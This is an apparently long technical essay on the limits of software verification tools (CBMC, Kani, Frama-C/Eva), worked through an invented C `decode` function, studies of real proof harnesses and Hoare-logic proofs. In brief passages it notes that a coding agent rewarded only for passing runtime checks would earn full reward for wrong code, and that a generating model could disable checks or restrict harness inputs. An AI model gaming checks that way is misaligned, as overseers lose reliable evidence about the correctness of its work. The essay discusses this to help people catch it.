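Codex often added assumptions that excluded the vulnerable states, which is the same mistake as the narrow stub for `read_length`. Seeker's score provides little evidence about angelic assumptions, since 23 of its 57 runs timed out and 12 ended in an error.

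In six of its misses with one source file, the system reached the flaw and found the relevant precondition, but concluded that the callers or the default configuration always satisfy that precondition. Those bugs are latent in the sense used above, and a different configuration could make them active. The system also led to the discovery of 20 new confirmed vulnerabilities. Generating each harness with one source file took a little over two hours and cost about $3.

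### Concurrency, timing and the operating system

All the contracts so far describe one function running alone. Consider a version of `decode` that reads the length twice:

```c
if (read_length(msg) > 16)
    return -1;
uint8_t len = read_length(msg);
```

Under the verified contract "the result equals `msg[0]`, and nothing changes", both calls return the same number and the check proves the code safe. But if `msg` lies in memory that another process or a device can write to, the first byte may change from 5 to 200 between the two calls and cause an overflow. The stub that returns any value would expose this overflow, because it lets the two results differ. An engineer who thought only about sequential execution would probably dismiss the counterexample as a false alarm and replace the stub with the contract.

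*AutoSOUP* excludes programs whose threads share memory and can race. Wang and colleagues' contract method is likewise limited to sequential code without interrupt handlers that use shared data. When ESBMC compares values before and after a call, it accepts a function that sets a global variable to 99 and then back to 0, although an interrupt could read the 99. The proof for the FreeRTOS allocator has the same limit, even though several tasks may call the allocator on a real device.

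Ordinary models also don't represent timing. One of the known vulnerabilities that AutoSOUP missed depended on a timer's behaviour, which CBMC doesn't model. Another was a memory leak involving a project's own function for releasing memory, which CBMC didn't support.

Running the code doesn't fully solve the problem, because BMC-Agent replays counterexamples on the computer that runs the analysis, with only part of the target system's state. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss bugs that appear only on the deployed platform. The replay can also produce a fault through a sequence of calls that the real system would never allow, so someone who knows the platform still has to examine the result.

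## Checks that cover only runtime errors

The harness for `decode` does not check for writes outside `out`, because CBMC adds that check itself. CBMC can do this because C forbids such writes in every program. A *runtime error* is a fault like this one, whose definition does not depend on the program's purpose. Other examples are division by zero and a read through a null pointer. A failed assertion also counts, because once the assertion is in the code, the tool only has to check whether it can fail. Many runtime errors are also *undefined behaviour*, meaning that the language places no requirements on what the program does if they occur.

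A function can pass every check for runtime errors and still return the wrong answer for almost every message.

### Built-in checks in CBMC, Kani and Eva

According to the CProver manual, CBMC first runs a quick static analysis and turns suspicious operations into properties. The option `--show-properties` lists them, which is the most direct way to find out what a successful run covered. Kolyakov and colleagues count 17 built-in properties in CBMC 6 and 11 in Kani, with eight on by default in each. The table shows the main ones, along with those of Frama-C/Eva, the static analyser used in EVIDENT.

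| Tool | On by default | Available but off | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC 6 | Invalid pointers, array bounds, division by zero, signed overflow, invalid shifts, loop bounds that are too small | Memory leaks, unsigned overflow, conversions that lose part of a value, infinity and NaN ("not a number"), enum values out of range | Endless loops with an empty body |
| Kani | Invalid pointers, array bounds, division by zero, arithmetic overflow, panics (Rust's controlled crashes) | Invalid values, such as a `bool` that is neither 0 nor 1, and reads of uninitialised memory | Data races, violations of Rust's aliasing rules, changes to immutable data |
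| Eva | Invalid pointers, array bounds, uninitialised reads, division by zero, signed overflow, invalid shifts | Unsigned overflow, integer conversions that lose part of a value | Memory leaks |

CBMC's defaults from version 6.0, as listed in Ubuntu's *cbmc* manual page, also let `malloc` return a null pointer, so an ordinary run now finds the failed-allocation bug in the version of `decode` that creates its own buffer. If the program never released those buffers, it would eventually run out of memory, but an ordinary run would not report the leak because the leak check is off by default. Only two of the twelve CBMC projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied enable it.

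In C, unsigned arithmetic wraps around when it overflows. Hash functions rely on this, so checking for it by default would produce many useless reports. C also allows a conversion to lose part of a number, but this can defeat a safety test. Suppose a programmer tried to repair `decode` by computing `uint8_t need = len + 1` and rejecting any message for which `need` exceeds 17. A length of 255 gets through, because 256 doesn't fit into a byte and `need` becomes 0. CBMC's default checks then report the resulting write past the end of `out`, and an engineer can trace it back to the conversion. If the lost value had only led to a wrong total on an invoice, the default checks would have reported nothing.

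Roughly, Rust's aliasing rules allow either one reference that can change a piece of data or any number of references that can only read it. The compiler enforces these rules in ordinary code and relies on them when it optimises. In `unsafe` code, the programmer is partly responsible for following them and can break them with raw pointers. According to its manual, Kani doesn't track these rules. If a violation leads to an invalid access or a failed assertion, Kani detects that error but not the aliasing violation that caused it.

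Other tools can fill some of these gaps. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public campaign to prove that the library is free of undefined behaviour. Contributors used Kani for most functions and also wrote more than 50 proofs in VeriFast, a deductive tool that, unlike Kani, covers aliasing. The paper includes reads of uninitialised memory among the errors that Kani checks, but Kani's manual lists that check as optional and unstable, so other Kani results may not include it.

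### Tracking ranges with abstract interpretation

Eva works by *abstract interpretation*, a form of sound static analysis. At each point in the program, it describes all the possible values of each variable, in the simplest case with an interval.

In the repaired `decode`, the line `if (len > 16) return -1;` leaves `len` in the interval [0, 16]. At the top of the loop, `i` is 0 the first time and 0 or 1 after one iteration. An analyser could keep extending the interval in this way, but it usually jumps to a larger candidate and tests whether that is large enough. Take [0, 16] as the candidate. The loop body runs only when `i < len`, so `i` lies in [0, 15] there, and the body then adds one. Together with the starting value, this gives

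{0} ∪ ( ([0, 16] ∩ [0, 15]) + 1 ) = {0} ∪ [1, 16] = [0, 16]

Analysing the loop body again gives the same interval, so no further iteration can take `i` outside it. In effect, the analyser has found a loop invariant without help. Since `i` is at most 15 at every write to `out[i]`, the analyser raises no alarm. This result doesn't depend on an unwinding bound.

In the original function, which has no length check, the analyser correctly raises an alarm at the write.

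Intervals can also cause false alarms, because they don't record which values occur together. Suppose that `msg` has exactly `n` bytes and the repaired function also rejects messages with `n <= len`. Every read of `msg[i + 1]` is then safe, since `i + 1 <= len < n`. With intervals alone, the analyser has only the ranges [1, 16] for `i + 1` and [1, 256] for `n`, so it can't rule out a read of `msg[16]` from a five-byte message. Descriptions that relate variables to one another can remove this alarm, but they take more time and memory. CBMC wouldn't raise it, because its formula relates the values of `i`, `len` and `n` within a single execution.

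If the analyser raises no alarm, the error therefore can't happen in the analysed program. An alarm means only that the analyser couldn't exclude the error. Li and colleagues define the outcomes of EVIDENT in the same way. Their `still_a_bug` outcome covers every warning that Eva analysed and failed to rule out, whether or not the warning points to a real defect.

### Results that depend on a dismissed alarm

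After an alarm, Eva normally continues as if the error had not occurred, because C doesn't define what the program does after an invalid write. The rest of the analysis therefore depends on the alarm being false.

In the original `decode`, an analyser that makes full use of this assumption continues past the alarm with `i` at most 15, so `i` is at most 16 at the top of the loop. The loop ends only when `i` has reached `len`, so the analyser concludes that `len` is at most 16 and that `decode` never returns more than 16. If a caller uses the returned length as an index into a table with 17 entries, the analyser raises no alarm there, even though the real function can return 255. A developer who wrongly dismisses the alarm in `decode` therefore gets no warning about the error in the caller.

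Similarly, Kani's *Undefined Behaviour* states that Kani's results hold only if the program contains no undefined behaviour, and that Kani can't detect all of it. The Rust Reference, the language's official description, adds that undefined behaviour affects the entire program. If Rust code calls a C function that has undefined behaviour, the Rust code is affected too, so checking only the Rust code can't support a claim about the whole program.

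A user can also turn off individual checks for selected statements. According to the CProver manual, CBMC has supported this since version 5.12 through *pragmas*, which are special lines in the source code. Disabling a check is reasonable for a calculation that is supposed to wrap around. But a pragma that disabled pointer checks around the write in `decode` would hide the overflow, and the final line would still report success.

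Two other options on Ubuntu's *cbmc* manual page are worth looking for in a log. One restricts the run to a single property. The other converts the user's assertions into assumptions, so `assert(len <= 16)` would remove the 239 dangerous lengths from the search instead of exposing them.

Unsupported features usually do less harm, as long as the report counts them separately. In the Rust campaign, Kani's generator, Autoharness, produced 16,748 harnesses, and Kani verified 11,970 of them. The other 4,778 failed because of missing models, timeouts or unsupported features. Autoharness had already skipped many functions, including those with unresolved generic types. The library contains 33,955 functions, so the automatic results cover about a third of them.

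### A wrong copy with no runtime error

Here is another version of `decode`, with the length check in place and a different mistake:

```c
int decode(const uint8_t *msg, size_t n, uint8_t *out)
{
    uint8_t len = msg[0];
    if (len > 16) return -1;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        out[i] = msg[i];         /* should be msg[i + 1] */
    return len;
}
```

If a message contains the number 3 followed by the letters c, a and t, the caller should receive "cat". This version delivers the number 3 followed by "ca", because it copies the length byte as data and drops the last byte of the payload.

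CBMC reports success for this function with the original harness, which allows all 256-byte messages. The unwinding assertion passes at a bound of 16 iterations, and `decode` calls no other function that could have a bad model. The formula for the bounds check leaves out the values of the copied bytes, so the solver receives the same contradiction as for the correct repair. Eva would raise no alarm, and a sanitizer would report no errors on any message.

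The mistake makes memory safety slightly easier to prove, because the wrong version can read no further than `msg[15]`, while the correct version can read `msg[16]`. A tool that rewarded a coding agent only for passing runtime checks would give both versions the full reward.

Exposing this mistake with CBMC requires a property that relates `out` to `msg`, and neither the C language nor CBMC defines how the two should relate. A single unit test with the payload "cat" would also expose the mistake, which makes it more useful here than a complete proof of memory safety.

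The Rust campaign contains a harness with the same limitation. Rust's `wrapping_shl` shifts the bits of a number to the left. The generated harness calls it with two arbitrary numbers and discards the result, so an implementation that always returned 0 would pass. Cook and colleagues write that the absence of undefined behaviour is enough for memory safety but not for full correctness. Their Kani contracts mainly state safety conditions, but some of the VeriFast proofs also establish that operations on linked lists give the right results.

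### Defects that leave memory intact

Wrong results also occur in mature libraries. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) discusses one in `regex`, a Rust library that searches for patterns in text. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb" or a single "b". In "zabb", the first match is the whole text, but an older version of the library returned "b", which didn't cause a crash because "b" is a valid piece of the text.

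Someone else's *fuzzer*, a program that runs code on many random inputs, had missed this bug because it had no *oracle*, a way to tell whether an answer is right. For algorithms, matklad recommends comparing the fast implementation with a slow, simple one. A fuzzer that matklad wrote for the purpose found a different bug in the same version, then the one matklad was looking for. matklad admits that this is weak evidence for the method, since the target was known in advance.

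Security repairs can also introduce wrong behaviour. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities, with varying prompts and working methods. A patch counted as successful only if it closed all known routes of attack and made no erroneous change to the application's behaviour, and few patches met both conditions. Some fixed the immediate vulnerability but subtly changed what the program did, much as the wrong copy fixes the overflow in `decode` but damages the payload. The six vulnerabilities were chosen for their impact and complexity, so the failure rate for routine patches may well be lower.

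Checks that cover only runtime errors can miss a missing authorization check. Suppose a mail server function returns message number `id` to a user without checking who owns the message. Every access stays inside the mailbox array, and no language rule forbids user 5 from reading user 6's mail, so a runtime check reports no error. In the conference talk *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, Drescher (2026) attributes growing interest in such faults to memory-safe languages like Rust. The talk's case study covers how to build an oracle that recognises ways around site isolation, the browser mechanism that keeps data from different websites apart.

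A storage program might report that a record is saved before the record reaches the disk. The record is lost only if the power fails in between. To find this fault, a checker needs a model of a disk that can lose recent writes and a property requiring that records reported as saved survive a power failure.

Timing makes storage faults even harder to find. *Breaking the WAL* (Sverre, 2026) discusses a data race that had existed since 2010 in the write-ahead log of the database SQLite, where SQLite records changes before copying them into the main database file. SQLite's developers never saw the bug happen in normal use and had to add special code to trigger it. A data race is a runtime error in many languages, but a tool like Kani wouldn't detect one because it checks only sequential code.

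**Non-termination.** A program that hangs doesn't write outside its arrays. Imagine that someone repaired `decode` with this line:

```c
if (len > 16) while (1) { }      /* should return -1 */
```

One message with a length byte of 17 would freeze the program, but CBMC reports success. By default, it simplifies `while(1){}` to `assume(0)`, which removes every execution that enters the loop. The solver therefore checks only lengths from 0 to 16, as if the harness had assumed `msg[0] <= 16`. If a user turns this simplification off, the unwinding assertion detects the endless loop.

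When CBMC or Kani unrolls a loop, a passing unwinding assertion shows that the loop terminates on every input the harness allows. The loop contracts in the Rust campaign did not guarantee termination, because Kani could not yet check it for loops with contracts. Bounded checking can therefore prove termination where some unbounded proofs do not.

### Anthropic's study of logic bugs

In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), Fleischer, Matrosov, Carlini and Nasr define a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so a tool that waits for a crash or a sanitizer report will usually miss them.

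The team compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest ones worked best. The team began with historical bugs and then searched for *0-days*, vulnerabilities that the developers don't yet know about.

The two stages compensate for each other's weaknesses. With historical bugs, researchers know what a method should have found, but the model's training data may include information about the bug or its fix. Searching for unknown bugs avoids that problem, but researchers can't tell how many a method missed. The success of the simple methods suggests that ordinary development teams can start looking for logic bugs without building elaborate tools.

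A language model has access to information that a runtime check does not use. For `decode`, a comment, a protocol document or the code that sends the messages could show that the payload starts at the second byte. Anthropic had earlier built an agent that infers general properties from function names, comments and documentation, then writes tests that check those properties on many generated inputs.

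A model's report that it found no logic bugs doesn't prove that there are none. The model may also infer the wrong rule, especially if it relies on the code to infer it. It could infer from the wrong version of `decode`, for example, that the length byte belongs to the payload.

### What runtime checks can do without a specification

Checking only for runtime errors takes far less human work than proving that results are correct. In sixteen months, contributors to the Rust campaign wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand, and progress had levelled off by October 2025. Autoharness could produce more than twenty times as many because it doesn't need a description of what each function should do. It creates arbitrary arguments from the function's parameter types and calls the function. These checks also suit generated code because the built-in properties come from the language and the tool, so they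 aren't weakened if the model that wrote the function got the task wrong. The model can still switch off the checks or restrict the inputs, but either change is visible in the configuration or the harness.

The guarantee can cover more inputs than any test suite could run. Kani verified 622 `unsafe` functions that had no contract, so it assumed no preconditions. These functions can't cause any of the errors that Kani checks for, however other code calls them. Kani also verified 10,194 safe functions, following their calls into any `unsafe` code underneath.

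Runtime errors are often the ones attackers want. The original `decode` lets a message's sender overwrite memory beyond `out`, while the wrong copy only delivers a damaged payload. A proof of memory safety rules out a large, well-known class of attacks, though a missing authorization check can be just as serious as an overflow. Even Rust's standard library, which many people consider thoroughly tested, has had more than 74 soundness bugs reported in three years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) extends this kind of work to compiled code, proving security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

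Proofs of correct results also depend on these checks. Someone could prove that `decode` copies the right bytes into `out`, but another function that writes past the end of its own array could change those bytes before the caller reads them.

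## Coverage and mistakes in the proof harnesses of real projects

Bounds, input assumptions, models and weak properties can each hide the overflow in `decode`, but `decode` is an invented function, so it can't show how often real engineers make such mistakes. Kolyakov and colleagues looked for evidence in 2,005 harnesses they collected from 24 open-source projects. They recorded each harness's settings, reran it, measured its coverage and checked its properties for errors. They know of no earlier study that did this across projects.

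### Where the 2,005 harnesses come from

The researchers considered seven tools and chose Kani and CBMC. A preliminary GitHub search had found Kani in 96 repositories, CBMC in 38 and ESBMC, the third most common, in 10. A broader search found 1,602 candidate repositories. After excluding copies, tutorials and benchmarks, they selected 12 projects for each tool from the remaining 457, preferring popular and mature ones from a range of fields. The sample contains 1,320 CBMC harnesses and 685 for Kani.

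The sample is not random. Ten of the twelve CBMC projects come from Amazon Web Services or from FreeRTOS, which Amazon maintains, so the CBMC figures largely reflect how one company works. Differences between the two tools' results may also reflect the languages or kinds of software.

Most of the harnesses appear to be human-written, which makes the study a useful baseline for generated ones. Kolyakov and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit histories of only three projects, which contain 5.2% of the harnesses. The true share is probably higher. Delmas and colleagues report that they used an AI coding assistant to develop 153 harnesses for the timekeeping library hifitime. Kolyakov and colleagues also count 153 harnesses in hifitime, but hifitime isn't one of the three projects where they found signs of AI assistance. If these are the same harnesses, the AI-assisted share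 rises to about 13%.

### Typical settings

| | CBMC | Kani |
|---|---|---|
| Harnesses that set a loop bound | 68.9% | 25.3% |
| Harnesses that restrict the inputs | 78.7% | 32.7% |
| Harnesses that replace functions with models | 44.8% | 5.0% |
| Default checks switched on, across projects | 96.9% | 100% |
| Optional checks switched on, across projects | 52.8% | 0% |

**Bounds.** Across both tools, 54% of harnesses set a loop bound. The median of the largest bound in each of these harnesses is two, which usually allows one iteration. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, and only two harnesses failed them, so a small bound seldom means that the checker dropped executions. More likely, the function has no long loops, or the harness keeps its inputs short, in which case the proof covers only those short inputs. Only three projects use loop invariants.

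The harnesses have a median of one precondition and a maximum of 30, and 63% of them have at least one. These counts don't measure how much of the input space a harness excludes, because the researchers counted each assumption as one precondition, however many conditions it contained.

The researchers found 1,456 uses of models. Just under half were verified function contracts, and another 39% were unchecked stubs written in the harness file. The true number is higher because the count leaves out files of stand-ins that several harnesses share.

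**Properties.** No project switched off a default check. The FreeRTOS projects lack a few of the newer default checks only because they use an older version of CBMC. Projects use the optional checks much less, so a tool's defaults determine much of what its users verify.

Most projects also add their own properties. All twelve Kani projects have some harnesses that compare a result with the correct answer, but only six of the CBMC projects do. For example, one harness in the C library aws-c-common checks that an addition function returns the exact sum if it fits and the largest possible integer otherwise. Other properties are much weaker. A contract in mldsa-native, a digital signature library, requires only that the coefficients of a polynomial lie in a certain range, and a function that set them all to zero would satisfy it.

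**Outcomes.** Each harness was initially limited to 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. 97.2% completed, including 52 that needed a larger allowance. Of the 57 that didn't complete, 54 ran out of time or memory. The median running time was 0.62 seconds, but running times differed by a factor of up to 10,000 among harnesses that covered similar amounts of code, so the amount of code covered is a poor guide to how long any one harness will take.

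None of the completed runs found a property violation. This is weak evidence about the quality of the code, because the projects' own automated tests run the harnesses the same way the researchers did. A developer would probably have noticed a failing harness and fixed either it or the code.

### Properties that don't mean what their authors intended

The researchers asked GPT-6.1-sol to flag properties whose code seemed to differ from their intended meaning, and one researcher reviewed the flagged cases. They confirmed errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of those harnesses still verified successfully. The 35 harnesses are 1.7% of the sample, but the true share could be higher because nobody measured how many errors the model missed.

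In 24 of these harnesses, the property was wrong. Three of them, for example, assigned a value with `=` instead of comparing two values with `==`. The other 11 had the wrong or contradictory input constraints described earlier. The three cases below come from projects that many people would consider carefully verified.

The first is in mlkem-native, the encryption library from the ML-KEM case study. A function should copy the array `x` into `r` if `b` is zero and leave `r` unchanged otherwise. Simplified, its postcondition requires this for every index `i`:

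```c
r[i] == (b == 0 ? x[i] : old(r)[i])
```

Because `r` is a pointer, `old(r)` saves the address it held before the call, not the bytes stored there. After the call, `old(r)[i]` reads the same memory as `r[i]`, so the comparison is always true. If `b` isn't zero, the function could fill `r` with random bytes and still satisfy this postcondition.

mlkem-native's developers write that if a function's contract is too weak, the proof of its caller will fail. This safeguard works only when the caller's proof needs the missing guarantee. The project's CBMC proofs mainly concern memory safety and type safety, which seldom depend on whether `r` kept its old contents, so the callers' proofs can succeed without it.

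The second error is in s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. The assertion should check that a program has combined two bytes correctly into one number:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

In C, `==` binds more tightly than `|`, so the compiler parses this as `(hi << 8) | (lo == *dest)`. Whenever `hi` isn't zero, `hi << 8` isn't zero either, so the assertion passes whatever `*dest` contains. It can fail only when `hi` is zero, one of its 256 possible values. Parentheses around `(hi << 8) | lo` would fix it.

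The third is in x86_64, a Rust library for low-level access to Intel and AMD processors. One proof should cover the addresses for which an operation works normally, and another those for which it should panic:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;      // A and B are different
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both `A` and `B`, so `p` is always true. Because `panic_mode` is false in the proof of normal behaviour, the assumption excludes every input there. In the other proof, the assumption excludes nothing, so the proof isn't restricted to the special cases it was meant to cover.

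These three kinds of error account for 21 of the 35 harnesses, all of which verified. A reachability check would expose the error in x86_64, because no execution gets past the assumption. It would not expose the other two, because executions reach both properties and can violate them on some inputs. Deliberately breaking the code would reveal them. For example, the proof would still succeed if the first function overwrote `r` when `b` isn't zero.

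Such errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year rechecking the 169 existing proofs of aws-c-common, mostly with other tools. They found no new bugs in the library but several in its specifications, and their report led Amazon to review many similar proofs. One assertion could never be reached because it was inside a branch that ran only if `a` was both less than `b - 5` and at least `b + 5`. CBMC's coverage report had not revealed this, possibly for several years. In another case, a stand-in for a function that deletes a hash-table entry didn't reduce the number of entries, which hid a mistake in a different specification.

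### High coverage of a small part of the program

Median line coverage was 98% for the 1,781 harnesses with usable measurements, and 45% of them covered every line. These percentages count only the lines that a harness could reach by following function calls. If a harness calls one ten-line function and covers all ten lines, its coverage is 100%, even if the project has a million lines.

The researchers therefore also measured each project's function coverage, the share of its functions in which at least one harness reached at least one line. Larger projects tend to have lower function coverage. The Spearman correlation between the two is −0.85, where −1 would mean that the larger of any two projects always had the lower coverage. The calculation excludes one of the 24 projects because its harnesses reached none of its library functions.

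The projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions, but no project's harnesses reach more than 264. That is enough to cover nearly all of a small library, but only about 2% of the largest project. The streaming database Materialize has more than a million lines of code and six harnesses. A harness that tests a narrow scenario may also leave much of the code it can reach unused. In FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, a networking library, calls from the harnesses lead to 85% of the functions, but the checked executions enter only 42%.

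Low coverage is a useful warning, but it doesn't always indicate a mistake. Coverage was below 50% in 124 harnesses. About half of these used fixed inputs or settings that left other paths unexplored, and 46 scored low only because CBMC's report counted functions that the harness could never run. Seven used contracts in place of function bodies, and the remaining eight were vacuous.

High coverage is even weaker evidence that the property was adequate, because an execution can reach a line without the harness checking the result. The version of `decode` that copies the wrong bytes has full coverage, as does an assertion with misplaced parentheses. Priya and colleagues call code coverage "at best, a sanity check", partly because some lines remain uncovered for good reasons and there is no obvious passing score.

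Hifitime's earlier harnesses checked only that operations don't panic. When Delmas and colleagues added contracts that describe the correct results, they found six more bugs. In one, a function subtracted where it should have added, so it returned the wrong number of nanoseconds for durations below minus one century. An existing test expected the wrong number. The function didn't crash, so a harness that checks only for panics could cover every line of it and still succeed. However, two of the six bugs were arithmetic overflows of a kind that the older harnesses were already meant to detect, so checking for correct results doesn't explain all six discoveries.

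### Automatic harnesses for the Rust standard library

Generating the harnesses is one way to cover more functions. By October 2025, volunteers and Amazon staff had spent almost a year writing proofs for Rust's standard library by hand. In *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort*, Le Blanc and Lam (2025) counted 9,078 functions in the library's core component that were marked `unsafe` or used unsafe code internally. Only 361 of them, about 4%, had a Kani contract, and some of those contracts still had no accepted proof.

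The campaign's answer was Kani's generator, Autoharness. If a function has a contract, the automatic harness checks it. If it doesn't, Kani checks only for the runtime errors it supports. Cook and colleagues break the results down by kind of function:

| Kind of function | Harnesses produced | Verified | Verified with a contract | Verified without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 | 184 | 622 |
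| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 1,126 | 970 | 44 | 926 |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 | 67 | 10,127 |
| All | 16,748 | 11,970 | 295 | 11,675 |

The figure of 184 includes only the *unsafe* functions that have a contract and passed with an automatic harness. Across all kinds of functions, 295 with a contract passed with an automatic harness. Cook and colleagues add the 694 hand-written harnesses with contracts to get 989 functions verified against a contract, which they call the campaign's strongest guarantee. That total counts each hand-written harness as a separate function.

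Overall, 71% of the harnesses verified, but the rate was about 93% for ordinary safe functions and only 17% for unsafe ones. Unsafe functions account for four fifths of the 4,778 failures, although they were the main reason for the campaign. Many of them are correct only if the caller meets certain conditions, and a harness without a contract also tests arguments that violate those conditions. The campaign records such failures as "needs contract" and doesn't treat them as bugs. According to Kani's *Automatic Harness Generation* page, a check may also never finish, because users can't set a bound for a loop that has no contract.

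Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions, about half of the library. More than half of these are *generic*, meaning that they work with many types, so there is no single type to create a value for. Another 22% have parameters of types that Kani can't create values for, such as raw pointers and references. The successful results therefore leave out many functions that work directly with memory addresses, where memory errors are most likely.

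### What a pass means for an unsafe function without a contract

An unrestricted harness is the right test for a safe Rust function. Such a function must not cause undefined behaviour with any valid arguments, so it should need no precondition. A function that passes meets this requirement for all the errors Kani checks for.

Unsafe functions are different because some arguments are usually dangerous, and the author warns callers in a comment to avoid them. Yet 622 unsafe functions passed without a contract, which means that Kani found no error for any argument. For each one, either the `unsafe` marker is unnecessary or the danger is something that Kani doesn't check.

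This invented function is an example of the second case:

```rust
unsafe fn to_bool(b: u8) -> bool {
    std::mem::transmute(b)       // undefined unless b is 0 or 1
}
```

The function `to_bool` reinterprets a byte as a `bool`, which is undefined behaviour for 254 of the 256 byte values. According to Kani's *Soundness* page, Kani detects this only with an optional, unstable flag. Without the flag, an automatic harness would check all 256 values and succeed. That result would show that no argument causes an invalid memory access inside `to_bool`, but not that callers can safely pass any byte.

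Cook and colleagues first call such a pass a strong guarantee for the errors that Kani checks, and later describe the 622 functions as candidates from an automated search that still need human review or another kind of analysis. Both descriptions are right, but the second is the better guide to whether a function is safe to use. Michael Tautschnig, a coauthor of the paper, likewise calls these passes "a useful triage signal, not yet a complete safety proof" in the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026).

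A contract would help even where Kani can't detect the error directly. With the precondition `b <= 1`, the harness for `to_bool` would still pass, but verification would fail for a caller that passed an arbitrary byte.

The campaign has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library. Most of the problems it did find were in the descriptions of functions, including missing `unsafe` markers, incorrect safety comments and a wrong account of when a function panics. Proof authors found these because they had to state precisely what each function requires, which isn't necessary for an automatic harness without a contract. Cook and colleagues have begun using language models to turn the library's safety comments into contracts, but a person still has to review each contract. A faithful translation of a wrong comment will also be wrong, and an unnecessarily strict precondition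 could make a failing harness pass.

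## What a proof of functional correctness adds and still assumes

To prove more than the absence of runtime errors, an engineer has to specify what the program should produce, which for `decode` means which bytes of the message belong in `out`. A deductive proof can then cover every permitted message without an unwinding bound, and attempting it exposes both the overflow and the wrong copy. The proof still assumes that the specification matches what people want and that the software that checks and runs the program works correctly.

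### A contract for `decode`

Most deductive tools build on Hoare logic. Its basic statement is the *Hoare triple* {P} C {Q}, where C is a program, P its precondition and Q its postcondition. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of generated contracts for Rust programs, defines the triple as holding if the output satisfies Q whenever the input satisfies P and C terminates.

The proof here is for the repaired function, with `if (len > 16) return -1;` before the loop. Its precondition has three parts:

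- `msg` points to `n` readable bytes, and n > msg[0].
- `out` points to 16 writable bytes.
- The two areas of memory don't overlap.

The postcondition is

(msg[0] > 16 ⇒ result = −1) ∧ (msg[0] ≤ 16 ⇒ result = msg[0] ∧ ∀i (0 ≤ i < msg[0] ⇒ out[i] = msg[i+1]))

In words, the function rejects long payloads. Otherwise it returns the length and copies each payload byte to its place.

The precondition omits msg[0] ≤ 16 because assuming it would hide the overflow in the original function, as it did in the harness. Callers must satisfy the clause n > msg[0], as `on_message` did earlier by rejecting messages that were too short.

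The clause about overlap is easy to forget. If the message is 3, c, a, t and a caller passes an `out` that starts at `msg[2]`, the first write replaces the "a" with "c", the next iteration copies that "c" onward, and the caller receives "ccc". The postcondition still holds for the final memory, because the loop has damaged `msg` in the same way as `out`. The clause excludes such calls, and an engineer could also rewrite the postcondition to compare `out` with the message's original contents.

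### The proof, step by step

The loop invariant has to describe a copy that is partly finished:

**len = msg[0] ∧ 0 ≤ i ≤ len ≤ 16 ∧ ∀j (0 ≤ j < i ⇒ out[j] = msg[j+1])**

*Before the loop*, `i` is 0, and the function has already returned if `len` was above 16. No j satisfies 0 ≤ j < 0, so the last part is trivially true.

*During an iteration*, we assume that the invariant holds and that i < len. Then `i` is at most 15, so the write stays inside `out`, and i + 1 ≤ len < n, so the read stays inside `msg`. The assignment makes `out[i]` equal to `msg[i+1]`. It changes no earlier byte of `out` and, because the areas don't overlap, no byte of `msg`. The first i + 1 bytes are now correct, so the invariant holds again after `i` increases by one.

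*After the loop*, `i < len` is false and the invariant gives `i ≤ len`, so `i = len`. Substituting `len` for `i` in the last part of the invariant gives the copying clause of the postcondition, and the function returns `len`.

The triple covers only runs that end. The bad repair that looped forever on long messages would satisfy the triple, because it never returns a wrong answer for them. To prove termination as well, the engineer gives a quantity that falls with each iteration and can't go below zero, which here is len − i.

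Without the length check, the proof fails before the first iteration because `len` can be 255 and the invariant requires it to be at most 16. Deleting that requirement from the invariant makes the proof fail at the write instead, because `i < len` no longer implies `i < 16`.

The proof of the wrong copy, `out[i] = msg[i]`, fails at the step for one iteration. The invariant requires `out[0]` to equal `msg[1]`, but the assignment sets it to `msg[0]`. For the message 3, c, a, t, `out[0]` is 3 instead of c. No other invariant would make the proof succeed, because the code's result violates the postcondition.

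In Frama-C, the platform that includes Eva, a plug-in called WP proves contracts of this kind for C. To check for runtime errors, a second plug-in adds an assertion to each expression that could cause undefined behaviour, and WP then tries to prove the assertions, according to Frama-C's *RTE* page. A reader of a WP result should therefore check whether the run included these assertions. Even then, according to the second plug-in's manual, they do not cover C's strict-aliasing rule, which limits access to one object through pointers of different types.

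### What the contract leaves open

If the payload has three bytes, the contract doesn't restrict the values of `out[3]` through `out[15]`. A version of `decode` that filled them with part of someone's password would still satisfy it. So would one that wrote arbitrary bytes to `out` before returning −1. The proof covers the stated result completely, but an engineer who cares about the rest of the buffer has to add a clause about it to the contract.

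The contract for a small function often needs several clauses. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of programming tasks with specifications in Lean, includes an exercise to remove the element at a given position from an array. The postcondition requires the result to be one element shorter, earlier elements to stay in place and later ones to move one place left. Removing the third element of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong outputs [1, 2, 4], [2, 2, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 4, 4] each violate exactly one clause, so a contract that omitted any clause would accept one of them. Trying wrong outputs like these is an easy way to test a contract before attempting a proof.

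### A correct proof of the wrong contract

A verifier checks the program against the contract but has no access to the request that the contract came from. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list. If the contract requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it.

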